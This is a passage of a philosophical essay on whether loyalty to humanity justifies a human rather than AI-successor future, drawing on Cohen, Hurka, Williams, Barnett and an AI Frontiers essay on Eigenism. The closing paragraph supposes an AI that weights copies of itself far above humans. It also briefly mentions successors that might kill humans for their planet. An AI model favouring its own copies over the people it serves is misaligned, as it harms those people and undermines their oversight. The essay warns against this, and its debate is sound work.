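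He is right that a preference doesn't deserve respect merely because it is innate. But Panickssery can drop the word "hardwired" and say that she still holds the preference after thinking about its origin. Another commenter went further and said that final goals need no justification. Even if that is true, people have several final goals and still have to decide which should give way when two conflict.

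Loyalty to humanity also doesn't guarantee agreement with other humans. One commenter thought most people might decide, after reflection, that deliberately having an unenhanced child is abuse. In that case, other humans would threaten humanity as Panickssery knows it.

### Keeping what already exists

In "Rescuing Conservatism", the left-wing political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) apply his idea to humanity in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*. They build a better case for a position Savulescu had attacked six years earlier, but conclude that even the best version can't support everything that opponents of human enhancement want it to.

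Cohen imagines a college that teaches only undergraduates. New professors want to admit doctoral students because this would improve undergraduate teaching. An older professor objects that the college is a valuable creation and that its members have a special attachment to what it already is.

Cohen calls the first ground particular valuing, and it gives even outsiders a reason to preserve the college. Similarly, we might refuse to alter St Paul's Cathedral even if the changes would make it more beautiful. He calls the second ground personal valuing, and it applies only to people with the right connection to the thing valued. For example, a musician may keep the battered instrument she learned on, though nobody else has a reason to want it.

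Both grounds seem to apply to humanity. Cohen wouldn't want genetic engineers to remove all our bad features, such as envy, partly because those features help make humans the particular creatures we cherish. He also gives the simpler reason that "they are us".

The college example also helps to answer Barnett's comparison between AI replacing humans and one generation replacing the next. Every undergraduate leaves within a few years, but the college continues because new students join it, learn its habits and pass them on. Humanity continues in much the same way from one generation to the next, but it would not continue if machines killed everyone and started again. A college can also admit a new kind of member and remain the same college, as many men's colleges did when they admitted women. Similarly, artificial minds that joined human society gradually might continue it.

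Cohen defends a bias towards what exists, but a large enough gain in value can outweigh that bias. Suppose humanity is worth 100 and we count it as 150 because it already exists. We should then refuse a successor civilisation worth 120 but accept one worth 200. We can't tell from Cohen's examples how large the bonus should be.

Cohen's argument for preserving valuable things that already exist gives us a reason to keep humanity going, but it offers little guidance on who should settle the rest of space. Londoners can preserve St Paul's without making every new building a cathedral. Humanity today is eight billion people on one planet, and a human civilisation around distant stars is as hypothetical as a successor one.

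### From family to species

People have reasons to favour their families that don't obviously extend to eight billion strangers. Pugh and colleagues use the philosopher Thomas Hurka's account, on which partiality depends on a shared history and the good it has produced. On this account, a man has no reason to be partial to a perfect replica of his wife, because he has no history with the replica. A former SS soldier does share a history with his old comrades, but that history is evil, so it doesn't justify partiality towards them.

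Hurka thinks partiality towards fellow citizens can also be reasonable, though weaker, because even people who never meet may have built something valuable together, such as a national health service. Partiality towards humanity might be reasonable for the same reason. People across the world cooperated to eradicate smallpox, though others cooperated to run the slave trade. But Pugh and colleagues doubt that shared biology is enough to create a valuable relationship, and most humans have no closer tie to one another.

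Our tie to people who will live in a million years is weaker still. One of Barnett's critics suggested that we have inherited obligations from earlier generations and owe something similar to later ones, so we have no right to trade away our descendants' influence to AI systems. But the critic also thought that we have far fewer such obligations to the very distant future. That seems right if the obligations come from a chain of inheritance and cooperation, since people at opposite ends of it do almost nothing for each other.

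Shared history could also justify partiality towards some successors. An AI that had taught three generations of a family and nursed its dying members would share more history with them than a stranger on another continent does. If history and care justify partiality, the family might reasonably put the AI first. Anyone who would still put the stranger first must think that species matters apart from history and care, and the comparison with family doesn't support that view.

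Williams doesn't need the comparison, because he treats "it's a human being" as a reason that needs no further support. Pugh and colleagues object that his burning building example shows only that we do care about humans, or perhaps about persons of any kind. To test which it is, we could imagine a conscious robot and a human stranger in the building, with time to rescue only one. Most people would probably choose the human, but some might do so because they weren't sure the robot could suffer.

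### The North American test

Barnett's test replaces humans with North Americans in the claim "The future should belong to humans because others won't share human values". The result, "The future should belong to North Americans because others won't share North American values", sounds like a plan for conquest.

But some claims pass the test. "North Americans may keep their customs alive" sounds fine, and so does "North Americans may spend their taxes on their own hospitals first". The test casts doubt on claims to control everyone's future, such as human rule over the whole galaxy, but not on a group's wish to continue, such as humanity's wish to survive.

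A defender of humanity can reply that the rest of the world exists and has rights, while successors don't exist yet. If we never build them, we wrong nobody. This is a good reply until somebody builds a conscious AI.

The comparison with racism shows a further weakness in that reply. Someone might hope that all future people will be white, and want this to happen only through people's free choices. No existing person would lose anything, but most of us would find the hope ugly, probably because it expresses contempt for people of other races who are alive now. A preference for humans over minds that nobody has built doesn't express contempt for anyone, though it might if conscious AIs came to exist.

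Barnett also compares people who value the species to nationalists who care more about their nation's survival than about the people living in it. The comparison fits anyone who would let billions die to make the species slightly safer. But someone can want the Basque language to survive without valuing it more than the people who speak it, and most people who want humanity to survive probably see the species in a similar way.

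Williams observed that critically minded people tend to oppose group loyalty in dominant groups and to support it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Humans are dominant now, but if successors ran civilisation, "Defend humanity" might sound more like a minority's plea to keep its language than a nationalist slogan.

### What loyalty can justify

People who defend loyalty to humanity may mean that they are permitted to favour their own kind, that everyone has reason to favour humans, or that a human future is better in itself. Partiality alone supports only the first claim. A mother in a burning school may save her son first, but another child's father has no reason to save her son before his own, and a world in which her son survives isn't better than one in which the other child does.

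Panickssery seems to accept this. She cares more about her family than about yours, and thinks it would be weird to tell you to favour hers too. She expects people to agree about humanity anyway, because most of us want our own descendants to exist. That desire gives nearly every human a reason to favour human survival, but a successor has no such reason and may favour successors on the same principle.

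Cohen's particular valuing gives outsiders reasons too. A successor civilisation might have reason to preserve humanity, as a tourist has reason to want St Paul's preserved, though it wouldn't have to put humanity first. But no kind of partiality can show that a human future is better in itself. If human loyalty could show that, successors' loyalty could show that a successor future is better in itself, and these can't both be true.

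If these competing loyalties had no limits, the outcome would depend on force. Williams quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger that attacks him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down. Most people accept more limits than Stirner did. A parent may feed her own child first but may not steal another child's dinner. Similarly, humans may decline to build successors but may not torment conscious ones for convenience, and successors may prefer each other's company but may not kill us for our planet.

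People loyal to humanity may not need much space either. One of Panickssery's commenters proposed a bargain like the one in Forethought's newsletter, with ordinary human values governing everything within a billion light years. Another asked whether someone with ordinary values cares about anything outside the solar system. Panickssery herself hopes for more, and imagines our descendants spreading over other planets. The main objection to the bargain was that people with ordinary values wouldn't want to risk everything they care about for a small chance of somebody else's utopia.

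### Two uses of family loyalty

People who accept partiality can still disagree about AI. Barnett wrote in 2024 that "morality is allowed to be partial", and argued from this against long delays to AI. He put the chance of catastrophe at not much more than 10 per cent and feared that heavy regulation would mean his family and friends died before AI could help them. He had no strong urge to sacrifice everyone he loved for what he saw as a slightly better chance of preserving the species.

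The person he was arguing with also cared about living relatives, but thought a one-year pause at the right moment would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points. That would justify the pause even for the sake of an elderly relative who might die of cancer. They agreed that the improvement had to exceed roughly 0.7 points, the share of people who die each year, so they disagreed about how well a pause would work, not about whether to be loyal.

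*Suicidal Compassion*, a guest essay published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, argues from family loyalty against replacing humanity. It cites Singer's admiration for Paul Farmer, a doctor who thought that loving his own daughter more than other children was a failure of empathy. Most parents find that view chilling, and the essay presents the replacement of humanity as a result of the same impartiality. It warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs.

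The essay repeats an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. The estimate is not based on a survey. Much of the other evidence about influence consists of marriages, a shared house and links to effective altruism, and AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

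AI Frontiers also attacks a compromise that Bostrom and Carl Shulman describe, in which artificial minds that benefit enormously from resources get 99.99 per cent of them and humans get the rest. The essay compares the human share to a terrarium. But 0.01 per cent of the Virgo Supercluster is a billion stars, or one for every eight people now alive. Family loyalty doesn't obviously require more than that, but it does give people a strong reason to worry about whether they would receive their share.

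Barnett is thinking mostly of relatives who are already alive and may die soon, while the essay also defends the view that the human line should continue after them. A father could share both concerns, and want AI to cure his mother quickly but not to replace his grandchildren.

As an alternative to utilitarianism, an AI Frontiers essay recommends "Eigenism", a theory on which each individual weights others' wellbeing by how closely connected they are to that individual. The essay says this avoids the conclusion that AIs should replace us, but large numbers can overwhelm small weights. Suppose we gave each of Bostrom's 10²⁵ simulated minds only a trillionth of a person's weight. If everyone were equally happy, the minds would still count for a thousand times as much as the ten billion people who could live around the same star. To avoid this, Eigenists would have to cap the total weight of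 distant beings' interests.

The essay also suggests Eigenism as a morality for AIs, which could be dangerous for humans because an AI's closest connections might be to copies of itself. If it gave each copy a weight of 1 and each human a weight of 0.1, it would help a human instead of a copy only if the human stood to gain more than ten times as much. A utilitarian AI would help the human whenever the human stood to gain more. We would therefore be better off with the utilitarian AI when the human's gain was between one and ten times the copy's, unless engineers could make the Eigenist AI feel closer to us than to its copies.
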